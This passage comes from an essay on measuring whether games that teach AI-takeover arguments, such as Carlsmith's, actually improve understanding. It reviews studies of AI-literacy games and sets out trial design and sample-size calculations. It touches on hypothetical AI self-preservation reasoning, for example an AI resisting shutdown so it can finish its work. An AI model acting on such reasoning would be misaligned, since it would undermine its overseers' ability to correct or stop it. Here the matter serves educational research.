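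Question 1 covers Carlsmith's fourth step, question 2 covers his third, and question 3 covers the main objection to his fifth. Questions 4 and 5 are about how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. People who have never played a crisis game can answer all five, which matters because a control group has to take the same test.

People should answer in their own words, as with the earlier questions about what an audience believes. A marker can score each answer 1, 0 or −1, as in the party game about image generators. The marker shouldn't know whether an answer was written before or after the session, or which group its writer was in. These answers take longer to mark than multiple-choice ones, but people have no list of options from which to guess an answer like "because it can't finish its work".

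Before using the questions, the organiser should try them on a few people who know the subject well, half of them sceptics. If the believers score much higher, at least one question is measuring belief rather than understanding. The third question is the most likely to have this problem, because some believers will refuse to call any reason for confidence good. The organiser can safely replace it with "What would a sceptic say?"

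An organiser can add factual questions, such as what AI researchers' median estimate was in 2023, but these mostly test memory. Asking what AI agents can do now is more useful, since many of dvd's students thought that AI had barely changed in three years. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts*, a paper about a party game, similarly included questions about whether image generators still garbled text and distorted bodies, to see whether players had kept up with the technology.

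### What researchers have measured in games about AI

Researchers have tested quite a few games and simulations about AI, but all of them cover how AI works or everyday harms such as bias. Most of the studies are small, and their measures vary so much that it is hard to say whether games work.

The best comparison is in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, which randomly assigned 605 adults to use an interactive web page about an AI topic, read the same explanation as plain text, or get no lesson. Everyone answered two questions about a realistic case, such as a company whose AI sorts job applications, first identifying the problem and then choosing remedies. They also rated their own knowledge of AI.

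After adjusting for first-test scores, the three groups' results did not differ significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation group averaged 0.01 more than the readers and 0.04 more than the people who had no lesson. The paper's abstract nonetheless says that interactive simulations effectively enhance AI literacy, a claim based mainly on the rise in the simulation group's scores. But the fairness results showed that people also improved without a lesson, perhaps because the first test made them think or because the second was easier.

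One result favours teaching. On questions about other AI topics, the simulation group did better than people who had no lesson, but not significantly better than those who had read the text. The lesson may therefore have helped, while the interactivity added little.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to role-play in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Players took the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, copied example answers and then chose between responses to earn a reward, while a score tracked their performance. The game took about 15 minutes, and a control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The game would suit a class on Carlsmith's third step, because players find out for themselves that training rewards whatever the scoring system rates highly.

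The 274 participants then rated their own AI literacy on a 70-point scale. Players averaged 55.2 and viewers 51.4, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Unusually, Fan and colleagues also measured behaviour. Each participant interacted with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, give money for no stated reason or choose a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 per cent lower among players, which is a proportionally smaller difference in the share of people persuaded. For example, if the chatbot had persuaded half of the viewers, it would have persuaded about 37 per cent of the players.

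The players rated their own literacy higher, but this did not explain why they resisted better. They may have resisted better because the game included examples of persuasion and manipulation, whereas the video was about history. If so, a short lecture on how chatbots persuade people might have worked just as well. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands, and nobody tested them again later.

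In the same study, players' trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale, and trust among the viewers, who served as a control group, fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54. Without the control group, the drop among players would have looked like an effect of the game.

Sixteen teenage girls played the University of Washington's two games about bias, in which they tried to get an image generator to produce varied pictures of people. In one game, a secret saboteur tried to make the pictures less diverse. *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number who disagreed with "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from 7 to 13, and counts this as progress. But two of the games' aims were to teach players that some bias may be necessary and that not all of it is harmful. A girl who had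 learned this might well have moved to "neutral", yet the number who chose "neutral" fell from 9 to 2. The players may have learned the general lesson that AI bias is harmful better than they learned these qualifications. Their written reasons are better evidence, and several show that they had learned to spot stereotypes they had missed before.

Other studies show that the result can depend on the choice of test. In *Teaching AI with games* (2025), pupils who used a drawing game beat the control group on AI literacy and algorithmic thinking, but the control group did better on basic concepts. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), which studied a training course rather than a game, trainees clearly improved on the quizzes after each unit, but not on two general tests of AI literacy. A facilitator who writes both the game and the test can easily get good results on questions tied to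 the session, so at least one question should describe a situation that never came up in it.

In *AI Odyssey*, Ding and Holland (2025) tested a board game on three families. They measured literacy, confidence, interest, parental support and career plans, and filmed the sessions. This is a sensible way to improve a game, but three families are too few to show whether it teaches better than a book.

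### A trial of a takeover game

A good trial would start by advertising an evening about AI, without promising a game, so that nobody goes home when they get the lecture. Everyone takes the comprehension test first. The organiser then assigns people at random to three groups:

- The first plays the game and has a full debriefing.
- The second hears a lecture of the same length, with time for questions.
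- The third joins a waiting list, and plays after the trial is over.

A study can compare people who played the game with people on a waiting list to see whether the session taught anything, and with people who attended a lecture to see whether the game was worth the effort. A teacher with one free afternoon needs the second comparison. For it to be fair, the lecturer and the facilitator have to cover the same steps, examples and objections. They could both work from one sheet, written jointly by someone who believes AI poses an existential risk and someone who doubts it.

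All three groups take the test again at the end of the evening and once more six weeks later. The organiser should follow up with people who left early or didn't reply, and count them in the group they started in. If half of the bored players drop out, the scores of the remaining players will make the game look better than it was.

The organiser also has to decide and publish in advance what will count as success. Suppose a study measures comprehension, interest, worry, estimated probability and support for regulation, and the game affects none of them. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95⁵, if they are independent). The organiser should therefore correct for the number of tests, as Hoes and Gilardi did. For a takeover game, the main outcome should probably be the comprehension score after six weeks. Changes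 in estimated probability are worth reporting, but neither a rise nor a fall should count as success.

### How many people

The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. Researchers express this difference as a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 2 points and players average 1 point more than the lecture audience, the effect is 0.5.

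For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 15.7 / *d*²

people. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number. A first test makes the trial more efficient, because it explains some of the variation between people. If first and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the required number shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.7, that is 0.51.

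| Effect | People per group | With a first test correlated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 |

An organiser should plan for an effect size of 0.2. World Climate's before-and-after gains ranged from 0.20 to 0.38, and a game probably has a smaller advantage over a good lecture than over no activity at all. A study with three groups of 200 needs 600 people.

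The correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, a one-point difference on the first knowledge test predicted a difference of only 0.22 points on the second, compared with 0.83 for self-ratings. If that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, using the first test hardly reduces the number of people needed, which is still about 373 per group. The knowledge test's two multiple-choice questions were probably too few to measure knowledge reliably. Ten open questions should be more reliable, but the organiser would have to check this in a pilot.

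Players in the same session also affect one another, since they share a facilitator and perhaps one person who explains things unusually well. If 5 per cent of the variation in scores comes from which session people attended, and each session has 12 players, the trial needs 1.55 times as many players (1 + 11 × 0.05). That raises the number of players from 200 to 310, or about 26 sessions of the game.

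With a class of 24 split into two groups of 12, a single teacher could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, even with a good pretest. But the facilitators in the study of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games, enough to reach hundreds of players. If several groups that already run takeover games agreed on the same ten questions and used people on a waiting list for comparison, they could collect enough results to detect smaller effects within a year or two. Until then, a teacher can still learn a good deal by reading 24 answers to the question about the warehouse. If half the class writes that the AI is afraid of dying, the teacher can see that misunderstanding without a statistical test.
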